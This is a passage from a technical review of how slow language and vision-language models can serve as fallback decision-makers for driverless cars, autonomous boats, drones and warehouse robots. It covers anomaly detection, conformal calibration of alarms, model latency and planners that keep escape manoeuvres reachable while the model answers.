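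The Claims Journal account does not make clear whether the VLM contributed to that error. The car seems to have interpreted the signal correctly at first, so it may have failed to retain the instruction once the person who gave it was out of sight. Better recognition of hand signals would not necessarily fix that.

### Hazards that depend on meaning

Proponents have a better case where geometry gives no warning of the danger. Christensen and colleagues describe a standard method of avoiding collisions at sea. The software simulates a fixed set of course and speed changes, then scores each one for collision risk, breaches of the navigation rules and the effort of the manoeuvre. It treats a burning boat only as an object to avoid hitting. Camera-based detectors do not help much, because developers train them to recognise a limited list of objects that often omits fires and divers' flags.

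Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* gives the example of a vehicle on fire in the road ahead, with clear lanes beside it. A planner that checks only for free space would drive past. The VLM can recognise the fire and signal that the car should take another route or turn around.

Some experimental evidence supports using a language model in these cases. On 40 harbour scenes, Semantic Lookout's choices agreed with human judgement better than simple geometric rules such as keeping course or taking the path with the most clearance. In scenes with a fire, it also kept the vessel farther from the fire. However, the geometric rules were simplified stand-ins for a real collision avoidance system, which might have done better on some scenes.

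A sceptic could also point out that a diver's flag is a standard signal, so an engineer who thinks of it can train a detector for it. The same is true of fire. A general model's distinctive advantage would be recognising dangers nobody had thought of. Harbour scenes with fires only partly test this, because the researchers had to think of the fires to include them.

### How quickly a person can take over

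A remote operator has to notice an alert, work out what is happening and then act. Christensen and colleagues cite the first experiments on highly automated inland vessels, which suggest that a takeover may take more than 20 seconds even in simplified scenarios. A harbour boat moving at 5 knots covers about 50 metres in 20 seconds.

The operator may also be watching several vessels. Veitch, Alsos and colleagues (2024), in *Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels*, had 32 gamers and trained navigators supervise simulated ships. Each participant dealt with two critical events, one that the automation detected and handed over and one that they had to notice themselves. Participants did worse when they supervised three vessels instead of one, and when they had 20 seconds to respond instead of 60. Half an hour of passive watching bored them more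 than five minutes did, but had little effect on their performance. Neither the gamers nor the navigators outperformed the other group.

Participants also did worse without a decision support system. This suggests that a language model could have a more modest role, explaining the situation to the operator, who would still choose the manoeuvre.

Larger ships often allow more time. In *Time Budget for Merchant Ship Control Takeover*, Wróbel, Formela and colleagues surveyed 47 ship's captains about occasions when a junior officer had called them to the bridge. In their most stressful cases, the captains took an average of 3.1 minutes to get there and understand the situation, and had 8.1 minutes available on average. They usually had enough time, whereas a driver who needed three minutes to respond would be far too late.

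A few captains said they needed up to ten minutes in an emergency, which is longer than the average time available. All the figures come from memory, and they include the time taken to get to the bridge, which an operator already at a console would not need.

The survey also gives a reason to put alerts in words. The captains rated the junior officer's briefing as effective in 27 of 37 stressful handovers, but the bridge alarms as effective in only 18. A model's explanation might be more like a briefing than an alarm. Semantic Lookout gives a short reason with each choice, partly to help the operator catch up.

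Companies are already testing remote supervision of several ships at once. Workboat365's *Massterly Reaches Three-Vessel Remote Supervision Milestone* describes a trial in which one shore centre supervised three vessels. But supervising routine operation is easier than handling a sudden emergency, and Christensen and colleagues knew of no published demonstration in which one operator handled several vessels acceptably under realistic conditions.

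Together, the studies support giving the vessel a safe action to take for the first 20 seconds to a few minutes, but they do not show that a language model should choose that action. If holding position is safe, the vessel can do that and wait.

### The case for stopping, rules and people

In the freeway incidents, the cars kept going when they should have stopped. A car that stopped before the cones or stayed off the closed ramp would not have come near the workers. A language model whose job is to get a stuck vehicle moving could make this kind of error more likely, because it would look for a way around an obstacle that someone had put there on purpose.

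Stopping at freeway speed has its own risks, and the June recall notice suggests that some cars entered closed lanes while avoiding other hazards. The argument for stopping is therefore strongest for slow robots that are not in anyone's way. When Ceder and colleagues' warehouse robot stopped in blocked aisles, it failed to finish its task but never hit anything. For such a robot, a language model is worth using only if it saves enough time to justify the risk of a wrong answer, which can leave the robot worse off than standing still.

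Written rules also work better than talk of endless rare cases suggests. Waymo's cars used the four-way-stop rule to get through thousands of intersections with dark traffic signals, and Ceder and colleagues' rules handled most of their blocked layouts. An engineer can read a rule before the robot uses it and retest it after every change.

Rules can help even with events that nobody foresaw. New Californian regulations let emergency officials draw a boundary around an incident, after which a company's driverless vehicles may not enter the area and any already inside must leave, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited* gives the time limit as two minutes. A firefighter can keep driverless cars away from a burning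 building even if none of the cars can recognise a fire. The rule doesn't help if a car reaches the fire before the firefighters do.

A remote worker can also be held responsible for a decision. The worker can explain it afterwards, get more training or lose the job. The draft maritime rules rely on a responsible person. The navigation system may not change the voyage plan without that person's approval, and the person must be able to override the system at any time. Semantic Lookout meets both conditions, since the VLM chooses only a short manoeuvre and never edits the plan.

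The argument from responsibility is weaker for driverless cars. Under California's regulations, police can cite the company that owns a driverless car for a traffic violation. The company would be answerable whether the error came from a remote worker, a written rule or a VLM. However, the regulations also set standards for remote staff and require companies to answer calls from emergency officials within 30 seconds, so the state still expects a person to be available.

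A human's responsibility is also partly nominal if the human has no real chance to act. An operator who is watching three vessels and has 20 seconds to respond may be blamed for an accident that few people could have prevented. In that case, keeping a human in charge makes it clear who is responsible but doesn't make the vessel much safer.

### What Waymo and NVIDIA have built

In Waymo's driving software, a VLM informs decisions but does not make them. The fast part of the software combines camera, lidar (laser ranging) and radar data to track objects and support immediate decisions. The slow part is the VLM, which interprets rare and complex scenes from camera images. It was trained using Google's Gemini model and then fine-tuned on Waymo's driving data.

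Both parts feed into a decoder, which predicts what other road users will do and generates the car's trajectory. The VLM contributes what Waymo calls semantic "hints". Waymo explains in its *10 AI Lessons* that a VLM alone responds too slowly and estimates positions and distances too poorly to control a moving car.

A separate validation layer then checks every proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic laws. This resembles the monitor in a Simplex architecture, except that Waymo describes its layer as AI-based and says it uses techniques including reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). The layer can provide a second check, but Sha's argument for trusting a simple component does not automatically extend to it. The system as a whole did not keep the cars out of closed lanes.

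Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, defended this caution in an interview for Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*. He said that even the best AI models still hallucinate (produce confident falsehoods), and that a car cannot refresh the page and try again. He added that purely end-to-end systems, in which one network turns sensor data directly into steering commands, had not met Waymo's safety standard at the scale it operates. Axios notes that the standards Waymo recommends also favour Waymo, which has a long head start in testing and data. Still, Waymo is better placed than most to judge what its VLM can do, and it has not let the VLM drive.

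According to NVIDIA, its driving model Alpamayo 2 Super takes in views from all around the vehicle and can produce a planned trajectory, a label for the intended action (such as "yield") and a written explanation of the reasons for that action. The model is about three times the size of its 10-billion-parameter predecessors. NVIDIA intends it mainly for data centres, where developers can use its output to train smaller models (called distillation) and optimise those to run in real time in a car.

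NVIDIA reports that the model ranks first of nearly 40 on LingoQA, a benchmark of reasoning about driving scenes. This result is relevant to recognising unusual hazards, but answering questions about a scene is easier than driving through it safely. The model's written explanations could help engineers find out why a car did something odd, but they don't prevent the error. NVIDIA's announcement does not cover what checks the trajectory on board before the car follows it.

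A distilled model of this kind would drive in both ordinary and unusual conditions, so the car would not have to recognise unusual cases and hand them to another system. But ordinary driving would then also depend on a model that engineers cannot fully verify.

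## Can the robot tell when to call the model?

A language model in the fallback role usually runs only when other software calls it. In the typical arrangement described in *LASSA Architecture-Based Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control of Unmanned Underwater Vehicles* (2026), the vehicle follows its planned track and does not call the model while the estimated fault flag is zero. If the flag stays at zero during a real fault, the model cannot help, however good it is, because it is never called.

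The robot can call the model when a sensor reading leaves its normal range, when the controller reports that it has failed, or when a detector finds that the scene is unlike anything in the robot's experience.

### Sensor limits and controller errors

The simulated underwater vehicle of Halba and colleagues relies on sensor limits. Its software monitors four sensor channels and filters each one in three stages. A deadband filters out small deviations, a persistence test filters out brief ones, and a verification step comes last. The software raises a flag and sends the model a report only after all three stages. The report gives the symptom but not the cause.

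A limit that works in one phase of a mission may work less well in another. If the vehicle's centre of gravity shifts forward while it is cruising level, the nose-down pitch is easy to notice. The same fault is harder to notice during a descent, when the vehicle is already nose-down and getting deeper.

A flag also doesn't mean the controller has lost control. In half of the 480 trials, the shift was only 5 millimetres, which the tail fin could correct, so the right decision was to carry on. One of the four models, gemma4:12b, aborted the mission in every such trial it faced, so an unnecessary call can do harm if the model doesn't recognise that nothing needs doing.

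An even simpler trigger is the controller's own error report. The software calls the model when the optimiser finds no solution or misses its deadline. These reports are seldom false, but they miss some failures. The watchdog for missed deadlines stopped only six of Ceder and colleagues' 20 blocked runs, so the other 14 would have needed a separate progress check like WayFinder's. Neither the error report nor the progress check would respond to the burning rooftop.

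### Detecting an unfamiliar scene

AESOP, the 2024 system that Sinha and colleagues built for cases like the burning rooftop, compares each new scene with a store of scenes from normal operation:

1. An object detector describes what the camera sees in short phrases.
2. The software inserts these phrases into a fixed text that also describes the robot and its current task.
3. A language model converts the text into an embedding, a long list of numbers that can be treated as a vector. Texts with similar meanings tend to get vectors that point in similar directions. The model does not write an answer, which saves most of the time.
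4. The software compares the new vector e with every stored vector eᵢ and computes an anomaly score.

The simplest version of the score is

s(e) = −maxᵢ (eᵢ · e) / (‖eᵢ‖ ‖e‖)

The fraction is the cosine similarity of the two vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. The score depends only on the closest match in the store, and a higher score means a less familiar scene. Most of the experiments used the five closest matches instead of one.

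The software scores each stored scene against all the others and sets the alarm threshold at the 95th percentile of those scores. If 95% of the stored scenes have a closest match with a similarity of at least 0.90, the threshold is −0.90. A new scene whose closest match has a similarity of 0.84 scores −0.84, which is above the threshold, so the alarm goes off. The alarm starts a slower reasoning model, while the planner keeps several escape routes open.

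In a text-only test about an air taxi, this method classified 93% or 94% of scenes correctly with the two best embedding models. GPT-4 got 86% right when asked directly and allowed to reason step by step. The variety of the stored scenes mattered more than their number. The method can classify a dangerous "swarming flock of birds" as normal because it resembles the harmless "flying bird".

A driving test used the truck carrying traffic lights and the billboards showing stop signs. With embeddings from Mistral, a 7-billion-parameter model, the detector caught 95% of the anomalies and flagged 5% of the normal scenes. Two conventional detectors, which monitored the car's own object detector, caught 40%.

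However, the researchers had corrected the lists of objects by hand. With the uncorrected lists, the best average accuracy was 70%, partly because the object detector often described real stop signs as pictures of stop signs. The simulated graphics may explain some of these errors, since the detector had learned from real photographs. Still, if a text leaves out a fire, its embedding cannot reflect the fire.

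Speed is another limitation. On the drone's onboard computer, object detection and MPNet, a small embedding model, together ran at almost 20 checks a second. Mistral alone took about a third of a second per scene, which would allow about three checks a second. But MPNet was not the most accurate model in the driving test, where it caught only 69% of the anomalies.

Sinha and colleagues also removed the test routes from the store, so the car was driving on unfamiliar streets. False alarms rose from 5% to 19% with Mistral and to 57% with CLIP, which embeds the camera image directly and so also responds to harmless differences in appearance.

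### One false alarm a second

Even on familiar streets, a threshold at the 95% mark flags about 5% of normal scenes by design. At 20 checks a second, that averages one false alarm a second, or 28,800 in an eight-hour shift. AESOP's drone slows down after an alarm, and its reasoning model took about three seconds to answer, so the drone would spend nearly the whole shift waiting. To have only one false alarm per shift, the detector could wrongly flag only about 1 in 576,000 normal checks.

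Requiring several alarms in a row does little to prevent false alarms, because successive camera images are nearly identical. If the checks were independent, five consecutive false alarms would have a probability of 0.05⁵, or about 1 in 3 million, which would mean roughly one false alarm every five or six shifts. In practice, a harmless poster that the robot has never seen may stay in view for ten seconds and set off 200 alarms in a row. Requiring five in a row would only delay the first alarm by a fifth of a second.

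Limiting false alarms per run is more useful. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) calibrates its detector on complete runs, so the limit applies to the chance of any false alarm during a new successful run. If a warehouse robot makes 96 five-minute trips in an eight-hour shift, a limit of 1% per trip allows about one false alarm per shift.

### What conformal calibration guarantees

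AESOP's threshold is an ordinary quantile with no formal guarantee, and Sinha and colleagues leave stronger guarantees to future work. Conformal calibration is the usual way to get a formal guarantee. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) describes a simple version that uses only the highest score in each run.

An engineer records n successful runs, notes the highest anomaly score in each, and sorts these n values from low to high. For a false-alarm limit of α, the threshold is the k-th value, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up. With 99 runs and a limit of 5%, the threshold is the 95th value.

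Now the robot completes another successful run. If this run is of the same kind as the 99 recorded ones, its highest score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. The score exceeds the threshold only if it ranks in the top five, so the chance of a false alarm is 5%. This holds however the detector computes its scores.

For a limit of α, the method needs at least 1/α − 1 recorded runs, which is 19 for a limit of 5% and 99 for 1%. Calibrating single checks to a limit of 1 in 576,000 would take at least 575,999 checks, and these could not be neighbouring frames of the same video.

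The condition "no different in kind" is called exchangeability, and it requires every ordering of the old and new runs to be equally probable. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) lists ways real robots violate it, including worn hardware, drifting sensors, changed surroundings and operators who behave differently. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) adds that engineers cannot calibrate on tasks they do not yet have. If a warehouse rearranges its shelves, the new runs may all score near the top of the old ranking, and the 5% limit no longer applies.

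The guarantee also covers only false alarms, so a detector that never raised an alarm would satisfy it. Engineers can calibrate for missed alarms instead, as *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors* (2026) does for cameras that watch for fire. This requires recordings of the events the alarm should catch, and it assumes that new events will resemble the recorded ones. That assumption may be reasonable for fires, but it is much harder to defend for situations nobody foresaw.

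### Unfamiliar does not mean failing

Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar scenes would often call the model unnecessarily, because robots can succeed in unfamiliar conditions. In *VLA-Scope*, Zhu, Liu and Liu (2026) ran a VLA called OpenVLA on ten simulated tabletop tasks and altered the starting conditions in seven ways, such as moving the camera, changing the light or rewording the instruction. Of 1,400 altered runs, 751 succeeded and 649 failed, so an alarm on every altered scene would have been unnecessary more than half the time. The failure rate ranged from 27.5% for a changed layout to 77.5% for a changed camera view.

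VLA-Scope therefore has two stages. The first classifies the opening image and instruction as familiar or altered. Its AUC was 0.945, meaning it scored a randomly chosen altered scene higher than a randomly chosen normal one 94.5% of the time. Guessing would give 0.5. A nearest-match method similar to AESOP's reached 0.818 on the same scenes, though unlike VLA-Scope's classifier, it had no altered examples to learn from.

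If the first stage classifies a scene as altered, the second stage estimates the risk of failure as the robot works. It uses the type of alteration, the robot's movements so far (their size and jerkiness, and how often the gripper opens and closes) and the VLA's internal state. The robot could take at most 220 actions. The AUC for predicting failure rose from 0.685 after 10 actions to 0.850 after 60, but waiting longer leaves less time to act on the prediction.

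Repeated checks raised more false alarms here too. A single check after 60 actions caught 71% of the eventual failures and flagged 12.5% of the successes. When any alarm up to that point counted, the detector caught 84% of the failures but flagged 51% of the successes.

### How well the limits hold on new tasks

In *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing*, Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026) predict failure directly instead of measuring how familiar the situation is. Their detector, VLA-TuG, is a small network that reads a VLA's internal state at every step. They trained it on the part of each failed run before the mistake became apparent, so it would learn the signs that precede a failure. They count an alarm as early only if it comes no later than the mistake.

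The early-detection score is out of 100, and alarms unrelated to failure would get about 20. On one set of simulated tasks, VLA-TuG scored about 68 on tasks it had trained on and between 39 and 47 on new ones. On a real robot arm, it scored 48 on tasks it had trained on and 26 on new ones, so its early warnings on new tasks were only slightly better than chance.

The team also set two limits at once, a maximum rate of false alarms and a minimum rate of early detections. Their procedure tests many possible thresholds on recorded runs. It certifies a threshold only if the results would be very unlikely for one that broke either limit, and it abstains if none passes. They repeated this in 14 runs, each of which divided the simulated tasks into familiar and new ones:

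| False-alarm limit | Early-detection minimum | Certified | False-alarm limit held on new tasks | Early-detection minimum held on new tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | none found | 0 of 14 | – | – |
| 15% | 15% | 7 of 14 | 86% | 71% |
| 20% | 35% | 7 of 14 | 71% | 57% |
| 25% | 35% | 8 of 14 | 75% | 75% |
| 30% | 45% | 7 of 14 | 86% | 57% |
| 40% | 55% | 10 of 14 | 60% | 80% |
| 50% | 65% | 10 of 14 | 40% | 90% |

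On familiar tasks, both limits held in every certified case. The percentages for new tasks are rough because each covers only seven to ten cases, and some of those cases share the same tasks.

Simple conformal calibration, applied to the same detector with a 20% limit on false alarms, produced false alarms in an average of 19% of successful runs on familiar tasks. On new tasks, where the guarantee's condition did not hold, the average was 37%.

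Even when the limits hold, they may not be good enough. If a detector catches 35% of failures early and raises false alarms in 20% of successful runs, most of its alarms would be real in these tests, where about 58% of runs failed. But if a mature robot fails in one run out of 1,000, the same detector would average about 200 false alarms and 0.35 real ones per 1,000 runs. Only about one alarm in 570 would be real, so an operator would soon start ignoring them.

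### Missed alarms

Engineers can rate a fallback by its probability of failure on demand, which is the chance that it fails when called. This figure leaves out robot failures that the detector misses, because they never trigger a call. If the detector catches 35% of robot failures in time, the model can prevent at most 35% of them.

In VLA-Scope, the first stage classified 216 of the 1,400 altered scenes as familiar. The robot failed in 45 of these, and the second stage would never have computed a risk for them. The first stage also runs only once, at the start, so it cannot react to later changes.

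Other failures begin in familiar scenes. *EqC* (2026) notes that robot arms often fail in normal setups because an object slips, something blocks the camera or small errors add up. A detector of unfamiliar scenes would miss these failures.

Using several triggers together helps because they miss different problems, though each one adds its own false alarms. In one of Zhu and colleagues' examples, the estimated risk after 60 actions was 42%, just too low for an alarm. The arm then barely moved for more than 100 actions and ran out of time. A simple progress timer could have caught that.

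Published detection scores can make the problem look easier than it is if they use information the robot wouldn't have at the time. *When to Ask for Help* (Zhang, 2026) analysed 929 recorded runs of a robot system that occasionally calls a slow model. The pattern of calls predicted failure with an AUC of 0.93 when the calculation used information from the whole run, but the AUC fell to 0.62 when it used only the information available at the time.

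Zhang's rule is to call the slow model when the expected benefit exceeds the penalty for calling it. The expected benefit is the probability that the fast controller is failing, multiplied by how much the slow model would improve the outcome. If failures are equally likely to begin at every step and produce no detectable signs, the best policy is to call every √(2c/(wπ)) steps. Here c is the penalty for a call, w is the penalty for each step spent in an uncorrected failure, and π is the probability that a failure begins at a given step. If the penalty for a call equals that for 50 steps of failure, and the probability that a failure begins at a given step is 1 in 10,000, the interval is 1,000 steps, or 50 seconds at 20 steps a second.

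Calling the model at regular intervals doesn't depend on a detector, so it limits how long a failure can continue if the detector misses it. In this example, a missed failure would continue for 25 seconds on average before the next call. That delay is acceptable for a robot stuck in an aisle but too long for an aircraft descending towards a burning roof. A designer could instead require the aircraft to call the model before every final descent, while it can still turn away, whether or not an alarm has gone off.

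## How can a slow model choose a fallback while the robot is moving?

By the time a language model answers, a moving robot may no longer be able to carry out the recommended manoeuvre. The model also cannot reliably tell which manoeuvres were possible in the first place.

Several research groups deal with both problems by having conventional planning software prepare a short list of manoeuvres that the robot can carry out, so the model only has to pick one. In the most carefully worked-out version, the planner also steers the robot so that every manoeuvre on the list is still possible when the model answers.

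### Planning the fallback before the failure

That planner grew out of Fallback-Safe MPC, a method without a language model that Sinha and colleagues published in 2023. They designed it for robots whose camera-based perception may suddenly fail, like the aircraft taxiing in the rain. The robot may not know where it is after such a failure, so it needs an escape plan beforehand.

The planner therefore computes two plans at every step. The nominal plan heads for the goal, while the fallback plan ends in a recovery set and uses only measurements that would still be available after the failure, such as speed. Both plans must begin with the same command. The robot carries out that command, and the planner computes a new pair. If perception fails at the next step, the robot has already carried out the first command of the fallback plan, so it continues with the second. The stored plan in Black-Box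 Simplex works in much the same way.

The planner also allows for wind and the small errors the camera network makes in normal conditions. It uses bounds on both to work out every state the robot might reach, and requires every possible path to stay within limits and end in the recovery set. Sinha and colleagues prove that the robot then never breaks its limits, provided an initial pair of plans exists and the alarm goes off as soon as a perception error exceeds its bound.

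In one simulation, a drone had to cross a busy road with a landing area on either side. The planner kept the near side available as a landing place, slowed the drone before the road, and let it cross only after finding a plan that reached the far side. With a simpler planner that looked for a landing place only after the camera failed, the drone crash-landed in the road.

The taxiing aircraft's fallback was to brake to a stop. The team calibrated the alarm on 100 recorded runs so that it would miss at most 10% of perception faults. In the test runs with this setting, the aircraft never left the runway. More than 80% of the runs in which it stopped would otherwise have failed.

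Fallback-Safe MPC works without interpreting the scene. It starts the fallback at once and cannot return to normal operation afterwards. It chose which side of the road to land on based only on which side the drone could reach, so it would have landed the drone there even if people were having a picnic on that side.

### Keeping several escape routes open

AESOP, a 2024 system, detects anomalies by comparing each scene with a store of familiar ones. After an alarm, its language model either classifies the anomaly as harmless or selects one of several recovery sets, such as a field or a car park. The planner has to keep all of these sets reachable until the model responds.

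Carrying on may not achieve this, and stopping may not either. Suppose a drone is flying at 2.5 m/s towards two zones where it could safely hover. The near zone ends 4 metres ahead, and the far zone begins 7 metres ahead. The drone can speed up or brake at 2 m/s², the planner looks 4 seconds ahead, and the model may need 1.5 seconds to answer.

- If the drone keeps its speed while it waits, it travels 3.75 metres and then needs another 1.56 metres to stop. It overshoots the near zone and cannot get back within the 4 seconds.
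- If it brakes as hard as it can, it stops after 1.56 metres. It can still enter the near zone, but it no longer has time to reach the far one.
- If it brakes gently, at 0.5 m/s², it has travelled 3.19 metres and slowed to 1.75 m/s when the answer arrives. It can then stop just inside the near zone or speed up and stop in the far one.

Sinha and colleagues find such manoeuvres by solving one optimisation problem at every step. Let K be the largest number of steps the model may take to answer, and let T, which is larger than K, be the number of steps the planner looks ahead. The planner computes a nominal trajectory, numbered 0, and a recovery trajectory for each recovery set Rᵢ on its list. In trajectory i, xᵢ(k) is the robot's state after k steps and uᵢ(k) is its command at that point. The trajectories must meet these conditions:

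- xᵢ(0) = x and xᵢ(k+1) = f(xᵢ(k), uᵢ(k)). Every trajectory starts from the robot's current state x and follows its dynamics f.
- xᵢ(k) ∈ X and uᵢ(k) ∈ U. Every state stays within the safe limits X, and every command is one the motors can deliver.
- xᵢ(T+1) ∈ Rᵢ for every recovery trajectory. Each one ends in its own recovery set.
- uᵢ(0) = u₀(0). The nominal trajectory and all the recovery trajectories begin with the same command, as in Fallback-Safe MPC.
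- uᵢ(k) = uⱼ(k) for the first K steps of any two recovery trajectories i and j. The robot can therefore start its recovery before it knows where it is going.

The recovery trajectories share their first K steps, then split, with one going to each recovery set. The planner picks the solution whose nominal trajectory does best on the robot's ordinary task.

The robot then operates in three phases:

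1. Before an alarm, it carries out the first command, and the planner solves the problem again with the full K and T.
2. When the alarm goes off, the planner freezes its list of recovery sets, and the software queries the model. After k steps of waiting, the planner uses K − k and T − k, so the trunk gets shorter as the deadline approaches.
3. When the answer arrives, the planner steers the robot into the chosen recovery set, or resumes the task if the model considers the anomaly harmless.

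None of the conditions mentions slowing down, but the drone does so after an alarm because this keeps its options open.

### What the theorem guarantees

Sinha and colleagues prove that if the planner can find a solution for at least one recovery set at the start, this procedure always keeps the robot within its limits and able to reach at least one recovery set. Under the same condition, if the model chooses a recovery set, the robot is inside it within T + 1 steps of the alarm and stays there.

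The theorem does not guarantee that the robot has more than one option when the alarm goes off. Suppose two recovery trajectories share their next 15 commands. One step later they share only 14, but the planner needs 15 again and may not find a new pair that shares that many. The planner can always extend a single trajectory, because it doesn't have to match another one. If only one recovery set is on the list, the model can only choose between continuing and going to that set.

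The guarantee is stronger after an alarm. The number of shared commands the planner needs falls by one at each step, so every recovery set on the list at the time of the alarm stays reachable until the language model's answer arrives. In the simulations, the software looked for solutions with at least two recovery sets at a time.

The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the model chooses well. It would hold even if the model picked at random, or if the model classified a burning roof as harmless and the aircraft landed on it.

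The proof also assumes that the robot moves exactly as f predicts, with no wind. This makes it weaker in this respect than the 2023 result, which allowed for bounded disturbances. When the team flew a real drone, the planner's model did not account for the cushion of air near the ground, which pushed the drone upwards as it came in to land. The drone made a small jump before landing, and a blind spot in the position tracking may have contributed. The jump did no harm at under 1 m/s.

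### AESOP in simulation and in flight

The main test had 500 simulated drone flights, with a dangerous anomaly appearing between one and four seconds after the start. The drone could land on two grassy fields, a rooftop or a car park. A run counted as a success if the drone reached the recovery set that the model had chosen:

| Planner | Successful recoveries |
| --- | --- |
| AESOP | 100% |
| Fallback-Safe MPC, adapted to wait for the model | 23% |
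| Planner that looks for a recovery only after the answer | 15% |

The comparison shows that the escape plans available when the alarm goes off must still be available when the model responds. The adapted Fallback-Safe MPC had such plans at the alarm, but it kept flying towards its goal during the 1.5-second wait, and the options had often changed by the time the model responded. This is a harsh test of that planner, though, because the original version starts its fallback immediately.

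AESOP's perfect score mainly confirms that the software does what the theorem guarantees, because the simulated model always answered within the time allowed. Sinha and colleagues point out that the planner succeeds by design. The score also doesn't measure whether the model's choice was sensible.

In a separate text-only test, models read descriptions of anomalies that an air taxi might meet and decided whether it should continue or use a fallback. When GPT-4 reasoned step by step, it called for a fallback in 89% of the dangerous cases and 10% of the harmless ones. Without the reasoning, it called for one in only 65% of the dangerous cases and 6% of the harmless ones. GPT-3.5 with reasoning did so in 82% of the dangerous cases and 28% of the harmless ones.

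So even with a perfect planner, an air taxi relying on GPT-4 would carry on in about one in nine of these dangerous situations. The test also did not cover which fallback the model would pick, which Sinha and colleagues leave to future work.

In the flights with a real drone, the model did choose between fallbacks. The drone was supposed to land on a red box. When another drone was on it, the model sent the landing drone to a blue box, and when both boxes were occupied, to a holding zone. An unfamiliar keyboard on the floor also set off the alarm, but the model correctly let the landing go ahead. These demonstrations covered too few scenarios to estimate an error rate.

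### How long the robot has to wait

The simulations allowed 1.5 seconds for an answer, a figure from another group's measurements of GPT-4 with a chat-style prompt. But GPT-4 took 18.9 seconds on average when Sinha and colleagues timed it with step-by-step reasoning on their own task. At 2.5 m/s, the average speed in one of their simulated flights, a drone covers 3.75 metres in 1.5 seconds and about 47 metres in 18.9 seconds.

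The best judgement score, 89%, came from a model that needed 18.9 seconds. The best recovery rate, 100%, came from a different system, whose planner allowed 1.5 seconds and looked only 4 seconds ahead. The real drone used GPT-3.5, which was faster but less accurate.

A planner could allow for a 19-second wait by looking further ahead. A quadcopter would then spend most of the wait hovering or moving slowly, which is tolerable if alarms are rare. An aircraft that has to keep moving to stay in the air would need a safe circuit to fly, and many of its landing options might be out of reach by the end of the wait.

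Slow responses remain a problem with newer models. In *Slow Brain, Fast Planner*, Peng, He and colleagues (2026) timed nine VLMs choosing a path for a pavement robot, and the models' median response times ranged from 1.7 to 22 seconds. The table below lists two of these results alongside earlier measurements. The tasks and prompts differ, so only large differences are meaningful.

| Model | Typical latency | Distance at 2.5 m/s | Source |
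| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 with reasoning | 3.1 s | 8 m | Sinha and colleagues |
| GPT-4 with reasoning | 18.9 s | 47 m | Sinha and colleagues |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 7.1 s | 18 m | Christensen and colleagues |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 59.2 s | 148 m | Christensen and colleagues |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 1.7 s | 4 m | Peng and colleagues |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 8.1 s | 20 m | Peng and colleagues |

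Stronger models have since come out, but they aren't necessarily faster, especially if they are stronger because they reason for longer. It may be more useful that small, fast models have become good enough for some of these choices. In Peng and colleagues' test, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite chose almost as well as Gemini 3 Flash in about a fifth of the time. Speed alone isn't enough, though, since a small Qwen model answered in 2.7 seconds but chose worse paths than the robot's ordinary planner.

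AESOP also needs an upper limit on the latency rather than an average. For the real drone, Sinha and colleagues sent 500 queries to GPT-3.5 and set K to 4.3 seconds because 95% of the answers arrived within that time. No answer was late during the flights, but about one in twenty would be late if conditions stayed the same, and the theorem does not cover late answers. A designer would have to choose a default for them, such as the nearest landing site. Sinha and colleagues also leave this to future work.

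In the navigation system *C²Nav* (2026), a VLM ranks candidate views. If the ranking is invalid or no option passes the feasibility checks, the software keeps the current route state, collects a new observation and tries again, which suits a robot that has time to wait.

### Using an answer that is already out of date

Peng and colleagues avoid waiting altogether. Their robot's planner generates 64 candidate paths several times a second and gives each one a score. The software draws the best candidates on the camera image, and about once a second it sends a picture to a VLM, which picks a path. When the answer arrives, the planner has already moved on to new candidates, so the software gives a bonus to those that resemble the VLM's choice:

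score(i) = planner's score(i) + λ · e^(−Δt/τ) · similarity(i)

Here Δt is the age of the VLM's choice, λ sets how much influence the VLM has, and τ, typically 3 to 5 seconds, sets how quickly that influence fades. With τ at 4 seconds, a choice that is 1.7 seconds old has 65% of its original weight, and one that is 8.1 seconds old has 13%. If the VLM never returns a choice, the robot follows its planner.

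In simulation, the robot still succeeded more than 80% of the time when the VLM's answers arrived 5 seconds late. When it followed the VLM's old path directly, its success rate fell sharply once the delay exceeded 2 seconds.

The team also compared the chosen paths with those that human operators had driven. In difficult scenes, such as junctions and encounters with pedestrians, the planner's top-ranked path was on average 1.64 metres from the human's, and Gemini 3 Flash's choice was 1.16 metres away. The closest candidate was only 0.39 metres away, so the model could have chosen much better. In routine scenes, the VLM did worse than the planner. These results partly support using such a model only in off-nominal situations.

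Letting advice fade with age is reasonable for preferences such as staying on the pavement, but it would work poorly for a fire, which can be just as dangerous eight seconds after the warning. AESOP's planner handles that case better because it keeps the fallback options available while the language model decides. Peng and colleagues also describe any choice by the VLM as safe by construction, since the planner offers only feasible paths that avoid collisions. But their planner is a learned model, and its training encourages such paths without guaranteeing that each one is safe.

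### Choosing a manoeuvre for a boat

Semantic Lookout, the boat system from Christensen and colleagues, has simpler options. After an alert, the software draws straight paths ahead of the boat on a single camera image and discards any that leave the water or come within 40 pixels of something else. It keeps and numbers up to 15 well-separated paths, and option 0 is to hold position.

The VLM receives this picture once and returns a path number with a short explanation. At the time of the alert, the software fixes the paths to positions in the harbour, so path 11 still leads to the same place when the answer arrives. If the model times out, its answer is unreadable, or no path passes the checks, the boat holds position and notifies the operator.

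Unlike AESOP, Semantic Lookout has no planner that keeps the fallback options reachable while the model runs. It assumes the boat starts from rest. The 40-pixel margin is also only a rough substitute for a distance, since the same number of pixels covers more water farther from the camera.

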